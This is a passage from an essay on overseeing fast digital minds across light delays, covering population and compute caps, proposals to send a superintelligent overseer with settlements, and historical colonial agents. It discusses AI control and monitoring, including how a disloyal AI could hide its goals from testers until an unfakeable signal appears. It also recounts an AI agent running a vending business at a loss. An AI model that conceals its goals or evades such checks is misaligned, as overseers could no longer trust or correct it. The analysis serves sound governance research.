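In the Mars example, 1/p is about two minutes. An unpredictable two-minute wait for a free antenna would spoil the timing of an alarm, but the distance alone would not, because engineers can predict the light delay to Mars very accurately.

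### What thinking speeds up

The speedup multiplies p only if the deviation grows through thought. Plans, beliefs and software can change as fast as minds can work on them. Factories, rockets and chips also depend on materials that have to be dug up, heated, moved and assembled. If a project needs W units of thinking and B units of physical work, and the physical work has to wait for the thinking, it takes a clock time of

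W/s + B

Suppose that designing a factory takes five subjective years and building it takes one clock year. At s = 1,000, the design takes 44 hours of clock time, and at s = 1,000,000 it takes under three minutes. Although the minds at the higher speed think a thousand times faster, they open their factory less than two days earlier because construction still takes a year.

Supervisors on Earth would probably miss the whole design stage, but they would then have a year to watch the construction, enough for more than 20,000 loops of 24 minutes. The physical steps are therefore the best place to require their approval. Requiring it before construction begins would add only about half an hour, plus review time, to a year's work, whereas requiring it for each software update would hold up minds at s = 1,000 for weeks of their own time.

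Fast minds might find quicker ways to build, which would reduce B. They could also spend subjective centuries on a plan before ordering the first part, and people on Earth might then struggle to understand what they were approving.

A more serious difficulty is that slow construction limits what the minds can add but doesn't prevent misuse of the equipment they already have. Opening a valve or launching a rocket that is ready on its pad takes seconds. If equipment could do great harm before a correction from Earth could arrive, people on Earth would have to set limits on it in advance, and preferably build them into the machinery.

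### Population caps

Governments might want a population cap, a legal limit on how many digital minds may run at once in a distant settlement, to protect the minds' welfare or to stop the settlement from becoming too powerful. Signal delay hardly affects such a cap as long as each new mind needs new hardware. If a settlement near Neptune doubled its hardware every month, the hardware would grow by only 0.8 per cent in the 8.7 hours a signal takes, at most, to reach Earth and return. Adding an eight-hour review would raise that growth to only 1.6 per cent.

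Earth can allow for this growth by acting early. To keep a population below a cap K, it should send the order to stop when the reported number reaches

K × e^(−pτ)

For the settlement near Neptune, that is about 99 per cent of the cap.

Minds can multiply much faster than hardware, however, because fast minds can trade speed for numbers. Let C be the number of minds that a settlement's processors could run at human speed, M its total memory and m the memory that one mind needs. The number of minds N that can run at speedup s then has two limits:

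N ≤ C/s and N ≤ M/m

A settlement of 1,000 minds at s = 1,000 has enough processing power to run a million minds at human speed. If all 1,000 slowed to human speed, the settlement's population could grow a thousandfold without new processors, provided it had enough memory.

Memory may be the main limit for emulations, since each has its own brain to store. It would be less of a limit for copies of a single AI model, which can share one stored set of parameters, so that each copy needs separate memory only for its current work.

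Copying is also fast. If making a copy takes a minute and every copy can be copied in turn, one mind becomes 1,024 in ten minutes. The number could double 24 times during a 24-minute loop, so Earth would have to order a stop when the reported population was one seventeen-millionth of the cap. Earth could not enforce a cap on the number of minds this way.

Minds could also take turns running. A settlement with room to run 1,000 minds might store a million and run each for a thousandth of the time at s = 1,000. Each would then live at human speed on average, without the settlement breaking a rule that only 1,000 may run at once. A cap would therefore have to count stored minds that anyone intended to run again. It would also have to define one mind, which is harder for AI systems than for emulations. A model that holds a thousand conversations at once might count as one mind or as a thousand.

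A cap on computing avoids these counting problems. It limits C, which equals N × s when the processors are fully used, and therefore the total amount of thinking, however the settlement divides it up. C changes only as fast as someone can install hardware, which leaves Earth plenty of time to respond. Power use and waste heat also give outside observers some evidence of C.

A cap on computing would still be a poor substitute where the number of minds matters in itself. It would treat a million minds at human speed the same as a thousand at s = 1,000, even though the two groups would be very different if each mind had a vote or a claim to decent treatment. Better software can also get more thinking out of the same processors, and fast minds speed up software development, so Earth would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the amount of thinking steady.

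Capping both processing and memory, including storage, seems better than capping only one. Memory is physical, so it can't double in a minute, and it limits the number of separate emulations. Compression would raise that limit somewhat, and copies of an AI model would still need a separate rule.

### The time people take to decide

A signal can travel from Earth to anywhere closer than Neptune and back in less than an official's eight-hour working day. Problems in a population of fast minds would therefore be about as hard to notice and correct in a nearby data centre as on Mars.

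The next table applies Åström's limit of 0.33 to minds at s = 1,000. It gives the shortest doubling time, in subjective time, at which Earth could still keep a deviation under good control.

| Where the minds are | Earth decides at once | One-hour decision | Eight-hour decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | almost none | 88 days | 1.9 years |
| Moon | 1.5 hours | 88 days | 1.9 years |
| Mars, 12 light-minutes away | 35 days | 123 days | 2.0 years |
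| Neptune, at its farthest | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |

When a decision takes eight hours, moving the minds from Earth to Mars changes the result by only 5 per cent. Distance becomes the main difficulty only when the decision is made faster, which in practice means leaving it to a machine. An automatic monitor on Earth could handle very fast deviations in minds on Earth or the Moon, but for minds on Mars it could not handle any deviation that doubled in less than 35 subjective days.

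Even OpenAI's 35-second halt would let the mistaken idea spread by another 32 per cent. In a large enough population, the idea would grow almost two-million-fold in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to rule out a false alarm. That is more than it would grow during a signal's 24-minute round trip to Mars.

Legislation takes far longer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the European Union's AI Act applies to AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to delaying the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. In that time, a mind at s = 1,000 would do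 over 6,600 years of thinking.

Gardhouse and colleagues, who do not discuss minds at such speeds, argue that the EU's AI Act makes assumptions that become unreliable when a system plans and adapts for itself. The Act assumes that a system's limits are clear when a company releases it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that its human operators have clearly separate responsibilities. In their view, occasional checks do not give regulators the tools to oversee agents or intervene in what they do. Dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could also delay intervention.

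The opening example is a small vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run in its office for about a month in 2025. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. Results at Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and oversight, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

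These losses occurred because Claude made many small decisions between the occasions when anyone stepped in. No signal delay contributed, and Claude was not thinking a thousand times faster than the staff. A higher speedup would make this worse by fitting more decisions into the same gap. A legislature could argue that it needn't follow each decision, because laws set general rules and courts deal with breaches afterwards. That works for harms that can be repaired or compensated later, but the minds may have abandoned the practice a rule describes before the rule takes effect.

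### How operators handle distant machines today

Space agencies have dealt with long communication delays for decades, though with much slower machines. They usually leave urgent decisions to the machine and make less urgent ones on Earth. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) describes how NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers use cameras and onboard software to assess hazards and navigate on Mars. Wang considers purely manual control inadequate for many future missions because of communication delays, uncertain surroundings and decisions that can't wait.

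Perseverance drives at about four centimetres per second at most, so it could cover some 60 metres during a 24-minute loop, far enough to reach a rock or a sand trap that nobody on Earth had seen. Unlike someone balancing a stick, the rover can stop, and it usually gets into no further trouble while it is parked and waiting for instructions.

Voyager 1 is a more extreme case. On 14 November 2026, four days before the probe was one light-day from Earth, its team learned that it had stopped sending data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). An antenna in Canberra was receiving only the carrier, the radio wave on which the data is normally encoded. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) explains that engineers can learn something even from an empty carrier, because it would not reach Earth unless the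 transmitter worked and the antenna still pointed the right way. But any test they run takes at least two days to show a result.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* that engineers were still trying to diagnose the fault on 27 November. In the 13 days since they discovered it, they had had time for at most six exchanges with the probe.

Voyager 1 had a similar fault in November 2023, when one failed memory chip corrupted about 3 per cent of an onboard computer's memory, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). Engineers moved the affected code to undamaged memory and waited about 45 hours to learn whether the repair had worked. Readable data returned on 20 April 2024, some five months after the fault began, and normal science operations resumed by June. A signal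 could have made the round trip about 80 times in those five months. Most of the delay came from finding the fault and designing a repair, though 45-hour waits for test results slowed that work.

Voyager's engineers can take months to fix a problem because the probe's problems seldom grow quickly. It coasts through empty space, and a fault in its data system cannot change its course. Its power supply falls by about four watts a year, which gives the team plenty of warning. In the formula, p is close to zero even though τ is very large.

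Voyager 1's designers also gave it ways to keep p low when something goes wrong. In October 2026, antennas on Earth failed to detect its signal two days in a row. The signal returned the next day, before anyone had sent a command to investigate. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that a group of thrusters had gone offline and their backups had switched on, though engineers did not yet know what had caused the loss of contact. When the onboard computers detect such a fault, they put the probe into a stable state and pause normal operations, which gives people on Earth time to work out what happened.

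A settlement of digital minds could copy this by slowing down whenever a local monitor raised an alarm. Because p = sq, the highest speedup that meets Åström's limit is

s = 0.33/(qτ)

For Earth to respond in time to the idea that doubles its following every subjective day on Mars, the settlement would have to slow from 1,000 times human speed to about 29 times if Earth answered at once. If officials on Earth took eight hours to answer, the settlement would have to slow to 1.4 times human speed.

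## Could an overseer be sent along instead?

If a settlement slowed to 1.4 times human speed after every alarm, it would lose nearly all the benefit of thinking fast until a reply arrived from Earth. People on Earth could avoid this by sending an overseer with the settlers to act under rules set on Earth. It could notice trouble in a fraction of a second and respond without asking permission. But people there would have to trust its judgement, and an overseer strong enough to control a settlement could also abuse the settlers.

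### The nightwatchman proposal

The most detailed version of this idea is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay about settling other stars and galaxies. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Forethought argues that no distant government could do even this much. News that someone had conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach the neighbours, who would then rather strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others. Enforcement therefore has to be local and has to prevent violations.

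Even if star systems are easy to defend, Forethought sees three dangers in leaving each one to itself. Settlers might race to claim resources and waste much of them in the process. A reckless civilisation might destroy all the others, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that this could ever be done deliberately. A cruel civilisation might also create suffering on a vast scale without its neighbours intervening. Each of these may be very unlikely in any one system, but there could be so many systems that it happens somewhere.

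Forethought would require every probe leaving the solar system to carry an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, as an overseer. The overseer would keep what the essay calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that nobody in the colony could ever defeat it. To stay ahead, it might have to monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence was loyal to it or unable to interfere.

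The overseer would forbid attacks on other people's property, attempts to build weapons that could destroy everyone, and the creation of astronomical suffering, but would otherwise let the settlers govern themselves. To detect violations, it or a trusted delegate would probably audit how the colony used its computers and other resources. Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the overseer, so the system would spread with the settlers.

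The overseer could also enforce agreements between star systems. In an example from Forethought, Earl is on Earth and Andy is in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend resources on something Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep spending resources for two million years before he found out. An overseer in Andromeda could check that Andy was running the copies. It might also collect taxes for public goods such as research.

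Legitimate authorities could change the rules. Every overseer would adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it, and would learn to watch for any newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers, because science should be far advanced before anyone leaves the solar system.

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be far below one. If a billion galaxies each had a million settled systems, the chance of failure in any one system would have to be well under one in 10¹⁵. Forethought concedes that nobody could build such an overseer today, but hopes that backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct will eventually make one possible.

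The essay conditionally supports sending an overseer, but would "probably oppose it" without strong guarantees that the overseer would enforce only the narrow code.

### The space plan in *AI 2040*

Forethought took the idea from a passing remark in the *Space Governance Plan*, a supplement to *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040*, lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis".

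In the supplement, the overseer has a narrower job than in Forethought's essay. It stops a colony from sending probes to seize others' resources. The supplement also discusses using markets and votes to decide which actions are harmful enough to prevent, and Forethought points out that these would not work without a way to enforce the result.

The overseer would protect property allocated under a plan to divide up space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan in which people receive claims to space resources and can later sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also considers handing out a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. It warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they may spend the years before superintelligence trying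 to gain that power instead of reducing superintelligence's risks.

The plan also bans slavery and torture, though according to the supplement, deciding exactly what these terms cover might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI". In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader asked why AIs that could settle that question could not also settle the rest of moral philosophy. A team member replied that they might well be able to, but that giving AIs this ability could be very difficult and might not happen by default. This matters for an overseer of digital minds, because it would have to recognise suffering in minds unlike any its designers had met.

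### How an overseer could stay faithful

An overseer would have to keep its original goals through a very long working life. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine how an AI-run institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

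Their first step is to store the goals without error. The simplest method is to keep several copies of the data and trust the majority. If each of three copies of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of damage between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. The same method protects a computation if separate machines repeat each part and pass on the most common result. A calculation of w steps then takes work proportional to w log w, which is feasible even when w is huge. The goals could be stored as a written code or as a whole mind that knew what its creators had meant and could judge cases they never considered.

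But error correction does not stop a mind from changing its goals as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions that experience keeps altering, and an AI's might be too. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that for hard cases, the institution should start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to judge the case.

That copy's judgement might depend on how someone summarised the facts, so the institution would start several copies and give them the evidence in different orders. The copies could advise on how to brief one another and then discuss the case. When the only problem is random drift, a majority vote is enough. If each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and a vote of 11 about 0.03 per cent of the time.

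An overseer needs experience to do everyday work, so constant resets would make it incompetent. Finnveden and colleagues propose having less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones and test them in simulated crises. If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best.

Most of these steps work only if someone has already solved the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend.

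| Step | What it guards against | What it assumes about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Error-corrected storage | Damaged data | Nothing |
| Freshly reset copies | Goals that change with experience | The original mind had the right goals |
| Majority votes | Random drift | Most copies judge rightly, and their errors are independent |
| Supervision by other copies | Gradual corruption | The supervisors are loyal and understand what they see |
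| Simulated tests | Hidden disloyalty | The testers are loyal and can stage every situation that matters |

Resetting a mind that had bad goals from the start would only restore those goals. Tests before launch might reveal them, but Finnveden and colleagues warn that a disloyal AI could hide its goals until it saw a signal its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a very large number. They suggest supervising the AI closely whenever such a signal appears and using tools to read its internal workings.

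They think that the alignment problem is probably solvable for their purposes, given enough time and investment, because their institution needs only AI of about human level. The AI could also be inefficient, since a dominant institution could ban its rivals. Forethought's overseer is a harder case, because it is superintelligent and must control a colony that might build superintelligences of its own. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which proposes a similar overseer for Earth as part of a treaty between the United States and China, assumes that people have "basically figured out" how to train AIs they can trust.

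Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift if alignment were solved, though they have no argument that rules out every source of it. They warn that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human. An overseer made from a human emulation might start hundreds of copies a day and erase each one after a single judgement.

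### From galaxies to the solar system

The proposal is much less demanding within the solar system. If each of a hundred settlements had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of its overseer failing, the chance that any overseer ever failed would be only about 1 per cent. Earth would also hear of a failure within hours if anyone reported it, and could send ships to deal with it.

Those ships would take about seven months to reach Mars. In that time, settlers running at s = 1,000 would have centuries of subjective time to plan their defences, but only those seven months of physical time to build them. For the same reason, Earth could not safely send the settlers first and their overseer later. Forethought gives a similar warning about interstellar probes, since a rogue colony might outrun or overpower an overseer sent after it.

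Not every outpost would need an overseer. Forethought says that a probe would pose no threat if it travelled very slowly or could not copy itself. The equivalent in the solar system is a settlement that depends on Earth for its chips. A lease can still stop such a settlement, but an overseer would have to be in place before the settlement could make its own chips.

The motive for racing also exists within the solar system. *How to make the future better* argues that one country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent advantage by grabbing unowned resources there, and gives a billionfold increase in energy as an example. An overseer on Mars or near Neptune could stop its own settlement from doing this, but someone would also have to restrain governments and companies on Earth.

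As one safeguard, Forethought suggests that overseers could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Settlements around the Sun will never be that far apart, so their overseers would need some other date or condition for stepping down.

### When a new rule arrives late

A new rule from Earth would reach Neptune in a little over four hours, but it would rest on older information, because a report must first travel to Earth and people must then decide how to respond. If a legislature takes 30 days to decide, minds at s = 1,000 would live through about 82 subjective years on Mars, or 83 near Neptune, between sending the report and receiving the rule. At s = 1,000,000, they would live through more than 82,000.

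Suppose minds on Mars start merging their memories, and people on Earth learn that this harms the weaker partner. They ban it 30 days later. By then, the settlers may have given up the practice, found a safe way to do it, or spent a lifetime building their families and businesses around it. If the overseer simply enforced the ban, it might break up millions of relationships to prevent a harm that no longer existed.

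Earth could instead state the purpose of each rule and the facts behind it, and let the overseer check whether those facts still hold. It could also give the settlers time to adjust. At s = 1,000, a subjective year of notice would delay the rule by less than nine hours of clock time, which would make almost no difference to Earth.

The overseer could also ask Earth what a rule meant. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour central interpretation when goals are complex, as far as the speed of light allows, because many local interpreters might come to disagree and end up in conflict. But an overseer on Mars at s = 1,000 would wait days or weeks of its own time for a reply, even if Earth answered immediately. Until the reply arrived, it would need a safe provisional rule or a stored copy of the interpreter to consult. The copy would not reflect any change of mind on Earth since its last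 update.

All this favours a short code. A ban on launching unapproved ships would still make as much sense after 82 subjective years, but detailed rules about how minds should treat one another could be badly out of date on arrival.

Updates also create a security problem. Each would need a digital signature so that settlers could not forge it, and whoever held the signing key would command the strongest force in every settlement. If a faction on Earth seized the key at breakfast, its orders would reach Neptune by early afternoon. Overseers could refuse to apply any new rule until a waiting period had passed, during which a second authority could cancel it. But that would also delay an urgent warning about a new weapon. (Such a warning would have to be encrypted too, or it might teach the settlers how to build the weapon.)

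If the settlers voted on new rules, someone would have to decide who counted as a voter. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objected that people could break a staged division of space by cloning themselves, and a vote has the same weakness. The essay's author suggested counting all clones as one person. That might work for copies made on the day of the vote, but would be hard to defend for two copies that had lived apart for 500 subjective years.

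### How fast the overseer must run

An overseer that ran at human speed would bring back the delay it was sent to remove. Suppose the settlers run at s = 1,000 and the overseer needs one hour of its own thinking to notice a problem and respond. The last column of the table applies Åström's limit on how much a problem may grow during the delay.

| Overseer's speed | Response time on the clock | Response time for the settlers | Shortest doubling time it could control (subjective) |
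|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 42 days | 88 days |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 10 hours | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 2.1 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.36 seconds | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |

An overseer running at human speed could handle some tasks, such as inspecting a spacecraft that takes months to build. It could not protect fast minds from one another, because an hour of torture on its clock would last about six weeks for a victim at s = 1,000. It also could not easily protect itself, since an attack on its software might be over before it noticed.

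The cost of a fast overseer depends on how closely it watches. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of assigning one loyal AI to every person. They note that in 2022 anyone could rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the brain's computing power, for about $10 an hour. They conclude that even constant surveillance would take only a small fraction of what the economy could produce, since AIs would probably come to far outnumber people.

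That conclusion doesn't carry over to a population of fast digital minds. A watcher that keeps up with a mind at s = 1,000 needs about as much hardware as the mind does, or roughly $10,000 an hour at the same rental price. If φ is the fraction of activity that the overseer checks, and k is the work of checking divided by the work of the activity itself, the overseer uses a share of the settlement's computing equal to

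φk/(1 + φk)

If each mind has its own watcher, φ and k both equal 1, and surveillance takes half of all the computing. If checking an activity takes only a tenth as much computing as the activity itself, the share falls to 9 per cent. If the overseer then checks only a twentieth of the activity, it falls to 0.5 per cent. But random checks would miss most single acts, so the overseer would have to constantly watch the most dangerous points, such as launch sites, chip factories and its own hardware.

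The overseer might also run faster than its subjects. Hanson makes this point about the rulers of emulated minds in *The Age of Em*. A ruler who thought ten times faster than the population would have ten subjective days to consider each day's events. Hanson estimates that cost rises in proportion to speed, so this ruler would cost as much to run as ten ordinary citizens, which is little in a population of thousands.

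This advantage has a physical limit. By Sandberg's formula, an emulation at s = 10,000 has to fit within a radius of 150 metres, and one at s = 10,000,000 within 15 centimetres. If the settlers already ran at a million times human speed, their overseer couldn't run much faster. It would have to limit their speed instead, which works equally well because control depends on the ratio between the two speeds.

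An overseer that never improved would soon face settlers with better AI, however fast it ran. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant institution might have to keep its own AI at the cutting edge, possibly by banning anything superior. Such a ban would hold back the settlers' science. If the overseer upgraded itself, its goals might change, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest upgrading in small steps, with several copies of the older system checking each decision of a slightly stronger one.

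### Bad rules and shared flaws

Overseers that nobody can defeat could enforce a bad code for a very long time. Forethought accepts that this would be a form of lock-in. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around it. Forethought replies that the alternatives, such as a superintelligence that made all the important decisions, would lock in more, and that people should reflect carefully before they settle on any final version.

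The dispute over *AI 2040* gives an example of a rule that could go wrong. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* calls the scenario far better than most futures but objects that it would turn the wealth people hold when AGI arrives into permanent control of space. If claims to space could be sold, the rich would buy up those of the poor, much as a few owners gained control of Russian industry after the state gave citizens shares in the 1990s. An overseer that protected property would protect this concentrated ownership. The paper favors shares that nobody could sell, or leaving most of space unassigned until later generations could decide.

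A minimal code would not address other forms of lock-in. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion feared that religious believers would tell their AIs to keep them faithful forever, and that others would imitate them. Another thought few people would do this and expected most dogmas to change within a few hundred years regardless. At s = 1,000, a few hundred subjective years would take a few months of clock time.

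People could at least test a code within the solar system before relying on it. A reader who replied to *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and then doing it again. The first overseer could go to the Moon, where Earth could correct it within seconds, and later ones to Mars and beyond. Such trials would not reveal a flaw that appeared only after an overseer had grown too strong to correct.

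A flaw shared by every overseer could put all the settlements at risk. Forethought suggests using several different designs but notes that each extra design is another chance for one to be faulty. Suppose each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If all settlements use the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing them all. If ten designs are split equally among the settlements, there is a 9.6 per cent chance of losing at least a tenth of them. The expected loss is the same. Using several designs is therefore better when the harm from a failure stays within one settlement, but worse when a single failure could destroy everyone, as with vacuum decay.

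A third possibility is to put three overseers of different designs in each settlement and let them act only by majority. If their flaws were independent, the chance that at least two were faulty would be about 0.03 per cent. Full independence may be unrealistic, since the same researchers might train all three on similar data. The settlement would also have to pay for three overseers.

Within the solar system, Earth could also send a corrected overseer by radio. This would require hardware at the destination that the faulty overseer did not control, but an attacker could use the same hardware to replace a sound overseer with a hostile one.

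### Privacy, freedom and trust before launch

Forethought admits that surveillance would have to be fairly extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility, and that some people would find this incompatible with freedom or privacy. It argues that the overseer would look only for galactic-scale harms and could tolerate lesser offences such as tax evasion. It also hopes for AI systems that can check for a specific danger without revealing anything else they see.

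An overseer that audits how a computer is used would intrude more on digital minds than on humans, because it could be reading a digital person's thoughts rather than just learning about their activities. This would be hard to avoid when checking for suffering, since torture inside a computer needs no large factory and might look like any other computation from outside. The overseer could limit what others learned by reporting only whether it had found a violation, but it would still have to inspect the computations themselves. Apart from whether digital minds have a claim to rule themselves, a settlement that accepted a ban on weapons might still reasonably refuse this kind of inspection.

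Sending an overseer also means people must make the main decision before launch. Attestation could later show that the overseer was still running the approved software, but not that people had been right to approve it. Whoever wrote the rules and chose the design would gain power over the settlement for as long as the overseer lasted. Forethought says nobody should trust any current government with such power, since technology for finding terrorists can also find dissidents.

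Deciding before launch has some advantages. Engineers can open the hardware and spend years on tests, and rival governments can each examine the design. Once the settlers are running at s = 1,000, every day of hesitation gives them years of subjective time to act. Forethought would accept a delay in settling space to allow time for this work. The delay would have to bind everyone, because a single group that left early without an overseer could settle wherever it liked.

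## What happened when people were governed or directed across long delays?

Rulers dealt with slow messages for most of history, so there is some evidence of how delay affects authority. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* (2026) draws on it to make the bold claim that "distance, not ideology, ends empires." It argues that a hierarchy works only while commands and news travel fast enough to keep everyone synchronized. When the facts change before an answer can arrive, power passes to whoever runs the local systems. The essay therefore predicts that settlements beyond Earth will have many centres of authority, and it cites the Dutch and English East India companies among its precedents.

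The essay gives no example of an empire that ended because of distance, and it says elsewhere that empires "ruled by dispatch and delay". It also treats losing day-to-day control of distant agents as the same thing as losing territory, though rulers may lose that control and still keep the territory. There is good historical evidence that slow messages cause rulers to lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that they cause rulers to lose territory.

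### Company agents

A letter from Amsterdam took about eight months to reach Batavia (now Jakarta), the Asian headquarters of the Dutch East India Company. In the summer of 1619 the Dutch and English companies agreed in Europe to stop fighting each other. Their ships in Asia kept fighting because the news did not reach Java until the following March.

Distance also made it easy to steal. *The Agency Problem of Empire*, Hill's working paper on how Britain controlled its colonial governors, describes the temptations at the Hudson's Bay Company, which had a monopoly on the fur trade around the bay from 1670. An agent could buy the best furs with the company's goods, keep them for himself, and send London poorer ones bought with his own goods. To discourage this, the directors paid high salaries, demanded oaths and bonds, and searched cargo in both directions. They also came to hire almost entirely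 from the Orkney Islands, hoping men with a shared culture would behave better.

The Royal African Company, which traded in slaves, asked for bonds of up to ten times an agent's annual salary. It did less well, which Hill attributes mainly to disease. So many agents died, and so few survivors renewed their two- or three-year contracts, that neither a common culture nor the hope of a long career could develop.

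The Dutch company used similar restrictions against private trade. Hill argues that competition from the English company weakened these restrictions and made the Dutch company largely irrelevant by the end of the seventeenth century. That date is about a century too early, since the company remained a major power in Asia well into the eighteenth century and the Dutch state dissolved it only in 1799. It lasted almost 200 years even though replies between the Netherlands and Asia took well over a year. Its employees were notorious for enriching themselves, but they never declared Batavia, the company's Asian headquarters, independent.

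Agents of the English company went further and took territory. A letter from London to Calcutta took five to eight months by sailing ship, so nobody in India could expect an answer in less than a year. In February 1819 Stamford Raffles founded a trading post at Singapore without authority from London. The Dutch protested, and the two governments argued about it until 1824. By then Singapore was a thriving port, and Britain kept it.

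### What the telegraph changed

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson compiled a data set of the territory that great powers took by conquest or forced annexation between 1816 and 2014. He searched histories and government documents to find out who had ordered each acquisition. In 55 of the 251 cases he could classify (22 per cent), including Singapore, people on the spot had planned and carried out the acquisition without authorisation from the capital.

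Where the territory had no telegraph station, 45 of 120 acquisitions (38 per cent) were unauthorised, compared with 10 of 131 (8 per cent) where it had one. Telegraph lines spread over time and reached nearby places first, so Anderson controlled for the year and the distance from the capital. He also controlled for war, the form of the acquisition, the state's administrative capacity, its relative power and whether it was a democracy. With these controls, the chance of unauthorised expansion was still 23 percentage points lower where there was a telegraph station. Distance in kilometres had no significant effect in the same analysis, which suggests that the time a message took mattered more than how far it had to go.

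The data include only acquisitions that succeeded. When an agent seized something and the capital quietly told him to give it back, the episode often left little trace in the records. The comparison therefore can't measure how often agents tried, or how often their governments overruled them. Agents could also disobey when communication was fast. Japanese officers conquered Manchuria without authorisation in 1932, long after the telegraph had spread around the world.

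Leaders in the capital also kept some power to refuse conquests. Unauthorised acquisitions made up 32 per cent of those with little risk of trouble with another strong state, but only 9 per cent of the risky ones. Anderson takes this as a sign that leaders accepted a conquest more readily when it was unlikely to start a larger war. The agents in his data acted without authorisation, but they were enlarging their empires and still wanted the capital's flag, soldiers and approval.

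The Anglo-Zulu War shows how much harm distant officials' freedom to act could cause. According to Hill, Sir Bartle Frere, the governor of the Cape, and his colleague Theophilus Shepstone falsified their reports to make the peaceful Zulu king look like a threat. Fighting began in January 1879. South Africa had no telegraph cable to Europe yet, and news of the British defeat at Isandlwana took 20 days to reach London. The war cost London £4.9 million and killed many thousands of people. London recalled both men only after it had won the war.

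A faster link would not have made governors' reports true, so the British government needed another reason to trust them. Hill uses governors' salaries from 1864 to 1911 to test two possibilities. The first is that the government paid governors more than they could earn elsewhere so that they would fear dismissal. If so, it should have had less need to pay extra once the telegraph made governors easier to monitor. The second is that it let each colony keep the gains and bear the losses of its own administration, which would give people there a reason to care how well the governor did his job. Hill concludes that Britain relied mainly on the second method. Salaries are only indirect evidence of how governors behaved, but the result suggests that giving colonies a stake in good government helped Britain more than paying governors extra.

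### "I obey but I do not comply"

Spain ruled most of its American empire for about three centuries. A ship took about two and a half months to sail from Cádiz to Veracruz in Mexico and about four to return, and Peru was farther away. Letters often had to wait for a fleet as well.

Spanish officials could answer orders that no longer made sense when they arrived with the formula *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but I do not comply". The official acknowledged the king's authority, suspended the order and wrote back to explain why. According to a book review in the history magazine Not Even Past, officials did this when they thought a policy would harm the territory they governed. The review rejects the popular idea that the phrase shows a general contempt for law. The practice came from medieval Castile, where distances were much shorter.

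The New Laws of 1542 show how the crown benefited when distant officials could suspend its orders. The laws restricted colonists' rights to the labour and tribute of Indigenous people. In Mexico the royal inspector saw how angry the colonists were, suspended the most hated provisions and let the colonists appeal. The king repealed an important part of the laws in 1545. In Peru the viceroy insisted on enforcement, and the colonists rebelled and killed him in battle in January 1546. Spain did not recover Peru until 1548, after a new envoy had arrived with pardons to offer. Flexibility held the empire together, but it denied Indigenous labourers protection that the laws were meant to give them.

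The crown had ways to check its officials after they had acted. In a 1960 article, the historian John Leddy Phelan contrasted the formula with two of these checks. The *residencia* was a judicial review at the end of an official's term, when people he had governed could bring complaints. The *visita* was an inspection by a judge, which could come while the official was still in office. Both came too late to stop a bad decision, but they gave an official reason to think about how he would later defend it.

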